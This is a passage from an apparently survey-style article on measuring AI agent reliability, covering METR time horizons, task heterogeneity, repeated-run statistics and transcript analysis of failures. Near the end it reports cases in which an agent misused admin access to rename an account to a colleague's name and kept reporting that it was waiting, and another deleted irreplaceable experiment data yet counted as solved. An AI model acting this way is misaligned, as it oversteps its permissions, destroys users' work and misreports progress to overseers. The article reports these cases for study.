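| 20 hours | almost 0 | 20% | 10% | 16% |

The average success rate falls to 60% by 20 minutes but doesn't reach 40% until five hours. The curve plateaus between those lengths, where the agent fails most screen tasks but still completes most coding tasks. At the plateau's midpoint, 77 minutes, the slope is only 0.13.

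METR's formula cannot produce a plateau. The last column shows the curve from that formula that matches the average's 50% and 80% horizons, which are 77 minutes and 8 minutes. Its slope is about 0.6, the same as the slope METR gets when it fits Claude Opus 4.6 separately. The curve is nine percentage points above the average at 30 minutes and ten below it at four hours.

The height of the plateau depends on the mix of tasks. If coding tasks make up 80% of the benchmark, the plateau is near 80%, and the 80% horizon becomes very sensitive to the mix. That horizon is 54 minutes with 80% coding tasks and 30 minutes with 78%, although the agent's performance on each type of task is unchanged.

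Many mixtures have no visible plateau. If the two horizons differ by a factor of four instead of 60, the slope in the middle drops only from 2 to 1.3, which would be hard to notice in a few hundred results. Adding more types of task also removes the plateau. With five equally common types, whose horizons are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10 minutes to 10 hours, the slope in the middle is about 0.8, and the curve falls smoothly and gradually like the ones METR measures.

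### Domains, families, single tasks and agents

Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty because they come from different domains, such as coding and screen work. Difficulty also varies within a domain, where one family of similar problems can be harder than another, and within a family, where one task may contain an especially obscure bug. An agent may also struggle with a task that equally capable agents find easy, perhaps because its training left out the subject.

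Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model separates these effects. It writes the difficulty θ of task *i*, which takes a person time *T*, as

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *f* converts human time to difficulty, and ξ and ε are zero-mean random deviations for the task's family and for the individual task. The model also lets each agent's chance of success on each task vary around the value predicted from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, to allow for gaps specific to one agent.

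Differences in difficulty between individual tasks usually only lower the slope, because many small, independent deviations average out to a smooth spread. Differences between task families have the same effect if the suite has many families at each length. A large gap between two domains can produce a plateau between the agent's horizons in those domains, and this plateau moves to longer tasks as the agent improves. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes doesn't move this way, since in their model it occurs at the same human times for every agent. A gap peculiar to one agent changes only that agent's curve. Weakness in a whole subject may bend the curve, while scattered weaknesses only make it shallower.

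A curve can also have sudden steps if the mix of tasks changes with length. In METR's original data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the two-to-four-hour ones, as the forum user shash42 (2025) noted in *How to game the METR plot*. Only six tasks were in the longer group, and most were apparently cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic was cautious about training the model in hacking. The failures pulled the fitted 50% horizon down to 59 minutes, even though the model completed most of the one-to-two-hour tasks.

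The five eight-hour machine-learning research problems in METR's later suite differ widely in difficulty. According to Barry's note for METR, Claude Opus 4.5 always solved one of them, solved another half the time and two more a quarter of the time, and never solved the fifth. Of the four that Opus 4.5 did not always solve, its successor Opus 4.6 solved three in every run and the fourth in 86% of runs. Opus 4.6's fitted curve predicts only about 56% success at eight hours, so these problems were much easier for it than its overall results implied.

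Across METR's original suite, human time explains 83% of the variance in tasks' average success rates. A commenter on shash42's post recalculated the figure without the tasks that take people less than a minute and got 51%, which leaves about half of the variation among the longer tasks unexplained by human time. A METR researcher replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers this percentage. If every task took 47 minutes, human time would explain none of the variation, even if it predicted difficulty very well over a wider range.

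### Horizons and slopes in other domains

Much larger differences appear between domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. As of early 2025, the leading models had horizons ranging from 50 minutes to more than three hours on software, mathematics contests and science questions. Kwa's figure of 40 to 100 times shorter horizons for visual computer use also comes from this study.

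OSWorld is a computer-use benchmark in which an agent operates ordinary desktop programs. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI noted that people succeeded at about 73% of its tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds. The best AI systems then scored a little over 40%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do half of METR's hour-long software tasks. OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which don't affect tasks done by typing commands. Clicking errors may not be the whole explanation, because agents also had short horizons on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that gives them each page's structure as text.

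Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated that computers of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days if measured by chess. The estimate relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to human time, but it shows that a long horizon in one domain may reveal little about horizons in others. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

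The factor of 40 to 100 is approximate. METR could not estimate a slope for benchmarks that published only an overall score, so it assumed the average slope from its own suite and found the horizon that would produce the published score. At that slope, each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by about 1.8 (β ≈ 0.87). The estimate can be far off if the real slope is different, and METR says its uncertainty about OSWorld is high. Still, a score of about 40% on tasks with a median length of two minutes implies a horizon of around two minutes or less under almost any declining curve.

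METR could estimate slopes for some of the other benchmarks, and these differed too. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, success fell steeply as the time humans needed increased. METR suspects that the longer problems there are also harder in other ways. If so, the steep slope partly reflects how the benchmark's makers chose the tasks.

On Video-MME, which tests models with questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage explained this gentle decline, METR tested GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered success by 0.9 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video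 may require no more steps than one about a short video. Video length also doesn't measure how long a person needs to answer, because a viewer can skip through the video.

Price was no better as a measure of difficulty in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. The success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly correlated with a job's price range, although price should roughly track an engineer's hours. This surprised METR because the jobs seem to need skills similar to those needed for the tasks in its own suite. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that he still did not know why. Prices may also reflect urgency or the number of freelancers competing for a job, so this result is weaker evidence against human time as a measure of difficulty than a test with timed workers would be.

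### A nearly flat curve for office work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a much flatter curve on a far broader sample of work. They used 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, choosing ones that involve text and on which a language model might save time. They collected up to two examples of each task and gave every example to five models from a pool of 41. People with experience in the job rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more, meaning a manager would accept the answer without edits, counted as a success.

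The models succeeded 60% of the time on average, and a tenfold increase in human time lowered this by only 6.6 percentage points. The slope is about 0.12 in METR's units, compared with the shared slope of 0.84 on METR's suite. Extending the fitted curve would give a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of about three seconds, so horizons mean very little when success depends this weakly on length.

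Mixing different kinds of work does not explain this flatness. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to each of 22 job families, and the steepest, for personal care and service, had a slope of only 0.17 in METR's units. The slope for computing and mathematical jobs was 0.13, and about half of the families had slopes indistinguishable from zero. With few exceptions, curves for individual models were no steeper than the combined one.

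The models' success rates differed between fields even when tasks had similar average lengths. Legal tasks took people 10 hours on average, and models completed 50% of them. Construction and extraction tasks took 12 hours on average, and models completed 68% of the text-based ones. This 18-point gap is nearly three times the effect of making a task ten times longer.

Mertens and colleagues also considered whether errors in the human times had flattened their slope. When they refitted Kwa and colleagues' data, they got a slope four times as steep as the one from their own data. This is less than the sevenfold gap between 0.12 and 0.84, possibly because combining agents of different abilities also flattens a curve. Errors in their human times could explain the fourfold difference only if the median error were a factor of 5.5. Barry's figures for METR's expert estimates imply a median error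 of about a factor of two. Leaving the shortest tasks out of Kwa and colleagues' data barely changed its slope, so those tasks explain little of the difference.

Scatter in difficulty is also an unlikely explanation. By the flattening formula, reducing a slope of 0.84 to 0.12 would require a standard deviation equal to a factor of more than a million in human time. The hours a person needs for these tasks are probably a poor measure of what the model has to do. The prompts contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. For a job that takes a person two days of interviews and reading, the model may only have to write a page from facts already collected.

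Rating errors may also have flattened the curve. If raters sometimes reject good answers to easy tasks and accept bad answers to hard ones, success will appear to depend less on difficulty than it does. Mertens and colleagues doubt that imperfect ratings biased their results much, but the results still do not rule out a steeper curve for office work in which an agent has to find the information, edit files and talk to people.

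### Research tasks at OpenAI

Success rates also vary widely within a single company's research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers its staff's use of coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the report estimates that agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

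The 79% and 25% figures cover August 1 to October 18, and EconoTimes doesn't give task lengths for them. OpenAI separately estimated that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Since agents completed a smaller share of the longer tasks, part of the gap between 79% and 25% could be because monitoring tasks are shorter.

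A rough calculation suggests that length is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the code-writing and monitoring tasks. If the middle of the longer band is twice that of the shorter one, the fall from 46% to 35% corresponds to a slope of about 0.66. At that slope, the code-writing tasks would have to be about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks to account for the gap. That is possible, since a monitoring task might be a five-minute check. OpenAI's researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents, and the company warns that these choices may have changed over time, so the figures do not measure capability alone.

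### A typical task or a random task

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. The typical horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. Jonas Moss drew this distinction in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), a reanalysis of METR's results.

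Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 2 on tasks of average difficulty. At every length, half of the tasks are as hard as average tasks five times as long, and the other half are as easy as average tasks one-fifth as long. The agent would succeed on 80% of 30-minute tasks of average difficulty. It succeeds on 99% of the easier 30-minute tasks and 14% of the harder ones, so its chance on a random 30-minute task is 56%. Its typical 80% horizon, for tasks of average difficulty, is 30 minutes, while its marginal 80% horizon, for randomly chosen tasks, is about 10 minutes.

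The success rate on easier tasks can be at most 20 points above 80%, while the rate on harder tasks can be up to 80 points below it, so the easier tasks cannot make up for the harder ones. At one hour, the agent completes 96% of the easier tasks and 4% of the harder ones. The average is exactly 50%, so the two definitions give the same 50% horizon.

Moss estimated both horizons with a Bayesian model in which each task has its own discrimination and difficulty. Difficulty varies randomly around an average that rises with the logarithm of human time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published figure of 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR's figures referred to typical tasks and therefore overstated what agents could do at 80% reliability by about a factor of ten.

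In the comments, Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. Near one hour, METR fits the curve to every run on every task of about that length, including the unusually hard ones. METR also has no estimate of the average difficulty for each length, which it would need to calculate a typical horizon. Barry agreed and added that only a model that estimates tasks' difficulties separately needs an extra step to average over them. Moss conceded that METR's horizons were not typical but doubted that they were marginal, because METR does not explicitly average over random differences between tasks.

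Kwa and Barry have the better argument on this point, because a success curve is by definition an average over all tasks of each length, though METR's two-parameter curve may fit that average badly in places. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model does the explicit averaging that Moss asked for, and it barely changes the curves for the strongest agents. Moss's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also hard to reconcile with METR's results. If Sonnet's 50% horizon is 59 minutes, Moss's marginal 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes implies a slope of about 0.3, while METR's fit gave about 1.

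It is harder to determine how much tasks of the same length really differ in difficulty. Kwa pointed out that METR often had two or fewer timed human attempts at a task, and errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Removing these errors should therefore raise the 80% horizon to somewhere between METR's figure and the typical horizon. For the latest agent in Moss's chart, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes. By Kwa's reasoning, the marginal horizon should lie between these, but Moss estimated it at about five minutes.

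Barry had built his own Bayesian model, which also used the marginal definition. It gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. After a quick look at Moss's code, he suggested that the difference came from tasks whose human times were only estimates. Moss's model uses a single measure of spread for all tasks, so errors in those estimates count as real differences in difficulty. Barry handled the estimated tasks separately from those that people had completed under timed conditions, and calculated horizons only for the timed ones. He cautioned that his data selection may have raised his results, since his 50% horizons were often higher than METR's too. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had timed human results.

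Moss agreed that this could explain the gap and that a proper marginal estimate would require modeling errors in the human times. The public data include only one time per task, so the estimate would depend heavily on prior assumptions, which Moss thinks is true of 80% horizons generally.

Which horizon is more useful also depends on how well someone knows a task's length. A manager deciding whether to give a task to an agent can usually only guess how long it would take a person. If the guess is too low, the agent is more likely to fail than the manager expects. A horizon based on accurately timed tasks leaves out this risk, so it may be too optimistic for the manager, but it is better for comparing agents on tasks of known length. In his March note, Barry still listed models that separate difficulty from human time among those he had not explored enough to present, and he thought they were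 unlikely to move METR's horizons outside their published confidence intervals.

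## What repeated attempts at the same task show

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs on one-hour tasks. The first has an 80% chance of success on every task, while the second always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Their success curves pass through the same point, but repeating each task a few times reveals the difference. Two runs of the same task both succeed 64% of the time for the first agent (0.8 × 0.8) and 80% of the time for the second. Eight runs all have the same result about 17% of the time for the first agent (0.8⁸ + 0.2⁸) and every time for the second.

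### Variation within tasks and between tasks

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If μ is the agent's overall success rate, the variance of a single run on a random task is μ(1 − μ), which is 0.16 for both agents. A standard result, the law of total variance, splits it in two:

$$\mu(1-\mu) = \text{E}[p(1-p)] + \text{Var}(p)$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task, and the average and variance on the right are taken across tasks. The first term measures how much results vary between runs of the same task, and the second measures how much the chance of success varies from task to task. The first agent's variance is all within tasks, while the second agent's is all between them.

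We can't observe a task's success probability *p* directly, but two runs per task are enough to estimate the within-task and between-task variance. Since *p*² is the chance that both runs succeed, the within-task variance is the single-run success rate minus the rate at which both runs succeed. That gives 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16 for the first agent and 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 for the second. The intraclass correlation, which is the between-task share of the total variance, is therefore 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

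Repeated runs are no substitute for more tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows this with a simulated benchmark of 20 tasks, each run 20 times, with an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure is 7.3 points because a different set of 20 tasks might be easier or harder. Extra runs reduce only the within-task part of the error.

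### pass^k

A company that uses an agent for customer service needs it to handle the same request correctly every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, therefore proposed pass^k, the probability that *k* runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If *c* out of *n* runs of a task succeeded, the unbiased estimate for that task is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

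which is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%.

Squaring the pass rate of 6/8 gives 56%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because it effectively counts pairs made of the same run twice. The error can be large when there are few runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task and attempts it twice, the squared pass rate is 1 a quarter of the time, 1/4 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average is 37.5%, while the true pass^2 is 25%.

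In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task in all eight of eight runs, was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if GPT-4o had always completed the same tasks and always failed the rest. The measured value is between the two, so the tasks differed in difficulty and results also varied from run to run.

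A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu used it to study how reinforcement learning changed the performance of Qwen-3.8-27b, an open model, on about 500 business tasks. The training raised the single-run success rate in all five business areas, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. But pass@5 and pass@20 were statistically indistinguishable before and after. The training seems mostly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already complete some of the time.

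### How often runs agree

Nguyen and Fithian call all of one agent's runs on one task a runset. In METR's data, 83% of runsets were unanimous, meaning every run succeeded or every run failed. If runs were independent and each task's success probability matched the fitted curve, about 60% would have been unanimous. Even 60% is high because METR's tasks take from a second to 30 hours, and many are so easy or so hard for a given agent that its results don't vary.

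The curve implies that 40% of the runsets should have mixed results, but only 17% did. An agent's chance of success on an individual task must therefore usually be closer to 0 or 1 than the average for tasks of that length. For example, the outcome could be certain in 57% of the runsets while the other 43% behave as the curve predicts, though many other patterns would also fit.

The excess agreement between runs of the same task is easiest to see near an agent's 50% horizon, where about two-thirds of GPT-5's sets of runs were unanimous, with every run succeeding or every run failing. If every task had given the agent an even chance of success, only 3% of six-run sets would have been unanimous.

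Agreement between repeated attempts at the same task is strong evidence that random error does not fully explain the gradual fall in success. Tasks with the same human time differ a great deal in how likely a given agent is to complete them, though some of these differences come from errors in the human times. Finding out whether a task is hard for every agent or only for this one requires comparing agents.

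Chance still decides the outcomes in mixed runsets, and it can play some part in unanimous ones too. An agent with a 95% chance of succeeding at a task will succeed in all six of six runs 74% of the time. Even after eight successes in eight runs, the true chance of success could be as low as 69% at the 95% confidence level. Slips in a few percent of runs would therefore hardly reduce unanimity.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding agent that was also fairly consistent. The agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 19.5% of runs. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so all eight attempts had the same result on 73% of tasks. If the agent had been equally likely to solve every task, that would have happened on only about 18% of them. Differences between attempts at the same task accounted for 34% of the variance in results.

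Agents vary more between runs on some other benchmarks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA. On the hardest level, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an intraclass correlation of 0.30, so 70% of its variance was between runs of the same question. GPT-5 scored 44% with a correlation of 0.63. On the two easier levels, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.77 and 0.75 for GPT-5. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, reports correlations between 0.45 and 0.69 for four agents that each had three attempts per world. According to Princeton University's *Key Findings*, agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently, and the gap between pass@k and pass^k is substantial for every model it tracks.

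The intraclass correlation depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent, so Mustahsan and colleagues are too strict in recommending that a gain in accuracy be trusted only if the correlation rises too. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a correlation of zero, and so does one that succeeds 50% of the time on every task. Within-task variance is more informative about reliability, since it is 0.01 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second.

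### Horizons for several successes in a row

A success curve can also show how often several runs of the same task all succeed. In *The Reliability Gap*, Merlet Echavarría (2026) fitted such curves to METR's runs for four attempts. Zhao reports that the task length, in human time, at which all four runs succeed half the time was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on METR's older suite and 2.39 times shorter on Time Horizon 1.1.

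These ratios are small. If each run has an 84% chance of success, four independent runs all succeed about half the time. So if all tasks of the same length were equally hard for an agent, its four-run horizon would be its 84% horizon, which is about seven times shorter than its 50% horizon at the shared slope of 0.84. If repeated runs of a task always gave the same result, the four-run and 50% horizons would be equal. The measured ratios lie between one and about seven.

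### The two-run curve

The success curve alone doesn't show whether the hazard rises or falls during a task, but repeated runs can show this under further assumptions. Here κ denotes the shape of the hazard within a task, since *k* already counts runs in pass^k. The hazard falls during the task if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1.

In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task of length *t* with probability exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *Z* is the task's hazard multiplier and *s* sets the time scale. Two independent runs both succeed with the square of this probability, which doubles the exponent:

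$$e^{-2Z(t/s)^{\kappa}} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/\kappa}t/s\right)^{\kappa}}$$

The right-hand side is the chance of completing a single task 2^(1/κ) times as long with the same multiplier. This is true for every value of *Z*, so it is also true of the average over tasks. If *S* is the single-run curve and *S*₂ the curve for two successes, then

$$S_2(t) = S\left(2^{1/\kappa}\,t\right)$$

On a logarithmic time axis, the two-run curve is the single-run curve shifted left, and the size of the shift gives κ. If the hazard is constant, an agent completes a 30-minute task twice in a row as often as it completes a one-hour task once. The table gives the shift for a success curve with a slope (β) of 0.8. The single-run curve is the same in every row.

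| Within-task shape κ | Two-run curve shifts by a factor of | Both runs succeed at the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (falling hazard) | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 2 | 36% |
| 2 (rising hazard) | 1.4 | 43% |
| Infinite (runs always agree) | 1 | 50% |

The result assumes that runs of any given task are independent and that the multipliers have the same distribution at every task length. Zhao's estimate also assumes that the single-run curve is logistic. Interpreting κ as a measure of how the hazard changes during a task also requires the prefix assumption, which failed in Zhao's own checkpoint experiments.

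### What METR's runs give

Zhao applied the method to METR's public data, using 33 models on the older suite and 20 on Time Horizon 1.1. None of the main analyses gave a 95% interval for κ entirely below 1, so repeated runs provide no evidence that the hazard falls during a task.

Among the models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the interval for κ was entirely above 1 for all five on the older suite and for nine of the ten on the newer one. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated κ of 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4. Its 50% horizon in these data was about 11 hours, and the κ estimate implies that it would succeed twice in a row half the time on tasks just over seven and a half hours long. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for it, that length would be about 2.6 hours. Estimates for a single model are rough, since GPT-5's κ was 3.7 on the older suite and 2.2 on the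 newer one.

The results also depend on where the human times came from. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the interval for κ was above 1 for three of the five models on the older suite and for none of the ten on the newer one. Fewer tasks mean wider intervals, but the κ estimates also fell. Across all eligible models on the newer suite, the median κ was about 1.5 with all tasks, 1.3 with timed tasks and 1.0 with tasks whose human times were only estimated. Since both subsets give lower values than the full set, combining them may create part of the effect. Zhao names errors in the human times and the mix of tasks as possible causes but could not establish either.

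Three runs can be used to check the statistical model, which predicts that their curve will shift by 3^(1/κ). The shapes estimated from two and three runs differed significantly for five of 20 agents on the newer suite and three of 31 on the older one, so the model does not describe every agent well.

Zhao also describes an anonymous 2026 submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, which independently reached a similar conclusion. It used METR's repeated runs to estimate how much tasks differ in riskiness, without assuming a particular distribution, and found corrected shapes above 1. The agreement makes a calculation error less likely, but both analyses use METR's data and assume that difficulty is unrelated to length.

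Even without the prefix assumption, a κ of 2 means that among tasks with the same multiplier, success falls with length about as steeply as a curve with a slope of 2.4, much more steeply than METR's fitted curves. Most of the gradual fall would then come from differences between tasks of the same rated length. How much these differences contribute is uncertain because the results for timed tasks are weaker.

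### When agreement between runs misleads

Runs that start together may share a fault. If a website is down for an afternoon, all eight runs of a task that needs it will fail, and the agent will seem unable to do the task. Shared faults make κ look too large. Zhao compared runs that started close together with runs from different batches, and found no extra agreement within batches. But the test was weak, and would have detected an extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. When Zhao used only pairs from different batches, the interval for κ stayed above 1 for all five leading models on the older suite and for three of the five that had enough data on the newer one.

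*Contain, Conform, Compare* provides some evidence from another benchmark that success counts on individual tasks are repeatable. Its coding agent attempted the 128 tasks in two separate sessions, and the number of successes per task correlated at 0.92 between them. This agreement does not rule out faulty tasks, because a scoring program that rejects correct work will reject it in every session.

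Low randomness in the model's word choices has a similar effect. At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always chooses the most likely next word, so repeated runs can be nearly identical. An agent that confuses two files because of an unimportant detail in the instructions may then fail every time, though it would have succeeded with slightly different wording. Rabanser and colleagues' results with reworded instructions suggest that this is a practical concern. Rewording the task between runs would expose such failures.

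Disagreement between runs can also mislead, because it doesn't necessarily mean that errors occur at random steps. In a pilot for the checkpoint experiments, Zhao used 50 Tower of Hanoi puzzles that differed only in their disc labels. The intraclass correlation was 0.01, which looks like pure chance. But in 68 of 148 failures, the model made its first error at step 32, where it misapplied a rule. All 50 puzzles had the same difficult step, so it made none of them harder than the others, and the model got it right in some runs and wrong in others.

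Selective reruns and exclusions are harder to correct for. Evaluators may repeat a task because the first result surprised them, or drop tasks that every model solves. Zhao calculated that when the true κ is 1, the estimate falls to 0.87 if tasks the agent is likely to fail enter the analysis more often, and to 0.58 if tasks it is likely to solve enter more often. Both errors make a constant hazard look like a falling one, so they would not explain METR's high values, but other kinds of selection could push the estimate up. One cannot tell from the outcomes alone whether any such selection happened.

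### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A pass/fail score does not record whether two failed runs contain the same mistake or unrelated ones. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always chooses the same wrong answer has only bias, while one that chooses a different answer each time has mostly variance. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

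For a task scored only as pass or fail, the expected squared error is the failure rate, and it splits as follows:

$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Dividing the variance by the total gives *p*, so the inconsistent share of the error on a task equals the agent's success rate on it. That share is 80% for the agent with an 80% chance of success on every task and zero for the agent that always fails the same fifth of tasks.

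Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The questions covered science, general knowledge and AI safety, and the models also tried to fix real software bugs in SWE-bench. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the inconsistent share of its errors became. In SWE-bench, where the researchers recorded which of a task's automated tests each run passed, this means that on longer tasks, more of the failed tests were ones the model passed in other runs.

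Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain why longer runs are less consistent. To hold difficulty fixed, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were still much less consistent, although their average accuracy was about the same. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones did. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to inconsistency stayed level or rose with model size, but this trend was noisy.

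Zhao's model predicts the opposite trend with task length. With a slope of 0.84 and a κ of 2, about a third of the failures on very short tasks would be inconsistent, compared with 14% at the 50% horizon and almost none on much longer tasks, which the agent fails every time. The two results may still be compatible, because one is based on how long the model reasons and the other on how long the task takes a person. A model may reason longest when it is undecided between answers, while a task that takes a person 20 hours may be too hard for it.

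Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that badly specified training goals could make consistent errors dominate instead. They tested models from 2025, mostly on questions much shorter than the hardest tasks in METR's suite. Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistent part of the error but left the consistent part unchanged, so checking methods that rely on voting may miss consistent errors.

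### Predictions of the three explanations

Each row of the table is based on one explanation acting alone. For random error, all tasks of the same length have the same constant hazard. For slips, the agent fails 2% of its runs on tasks it can do. For task heterogeneity, the agent always completes some tasks and never completes the others.

| Explanation | Failures on easy tasks | Unanimity | pass^k as *k* grows |
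|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Rare on very short tasks, and roughly proportional to length | Lowest near the 50% horizon, where 3% of six-run sets agree | Falls towards zero; the 50% horizon for *k* successes is *k* times shorter |
| Slips | About 2% of runs on every easy task, however short | High on easy tasks, where 85% of eight-run sets agree | Falls slowly towards zero: 85% for eight runs and 13% for 100 |
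| Task heterogeneity | The same few tasks fail every time | Complete at every length | Stays at the share of tasks that the agent can complete |

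## What agent transcripts show about failures

When an agent fails the same easy task eight times out of eight, the task may need something the agent cannot do, or the scoring program may reject correct answers. Someone has to read the transcripts to find out why the agent failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines a transcript as the log of an agent's activity on a task. It contains the instructions, the model's reasoning and comments, its calls to tools such as a command line, and the tools' output.

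In one transcript from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

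The score for this run is a single failure. The transcript shows that the agent went wrong within the first fifth of its 98 actions and never noticed, although it encountered the evidence twice. The transcript also shows that the agent never restored the renamed account, a side effect the score leaves out.

Transcripts of successful runs can show worse failures. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, describe a run that counted as solved even though the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute.

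### Counting types of failure

Early studies sorted failed runs by type. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of their paper on time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared the failures of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with those of o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released about a year later. They read 63 failed runs and gave each one a single label.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
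|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The drop in repeated actions from 12 to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in abandoned tasks is of borderline significance. Both comparisons mix a change of model with a change of tasks. o1 could do more of the suite, so the tasks it failed were harder.

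Cemri and colleagues (2025) later built a larger catalogue of failures, drawn from systems in which several language models work together. For the first version, experts examined five such systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 types of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). These fell into three groups: poor design or specification, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The collection has since grown to more than 1,600 transcripts from seven systems, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

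How often each kind of failure occurs depends heavily on the tasks. *OdysseyArena* (2026) tests whether agents can work out how an environment behaves by exploring it. Of 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro, it found that 38 involved too little exploration, 27 involved memory lapses and 13 involved repeating invalid actions over and over. A run could have several of these faults. Repetition had almost vanished from o1's failures on METR's tasks, but it was common here in a much newer model.

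Finding rare types of failure requires reading far more transcripts. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. A random sample of 50 runs contained every broad category, but it took about 2,000 runs to find 99% of the detailed types. Misreading a tool's output, an error one would call a slip, was among the rarest.

These catalogues describe what went wrong in single runs, but not whether it would happen again. They label a failure as incorrect reasoning whether the agent reasoned correctly in its other seven runs of the same task or made the same mistake every time. The failure is a slip or a random error in the first case, while in the second the task probably requires something the agent cannot do.

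### Where runs first go wrong

Rahman and colleagues recorded where mistakes occurred as well as their type. They collected 2,518 runs from software engineering, terminal work, and biological data analysis. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models sorted 6,967 mistakes into 78 types.

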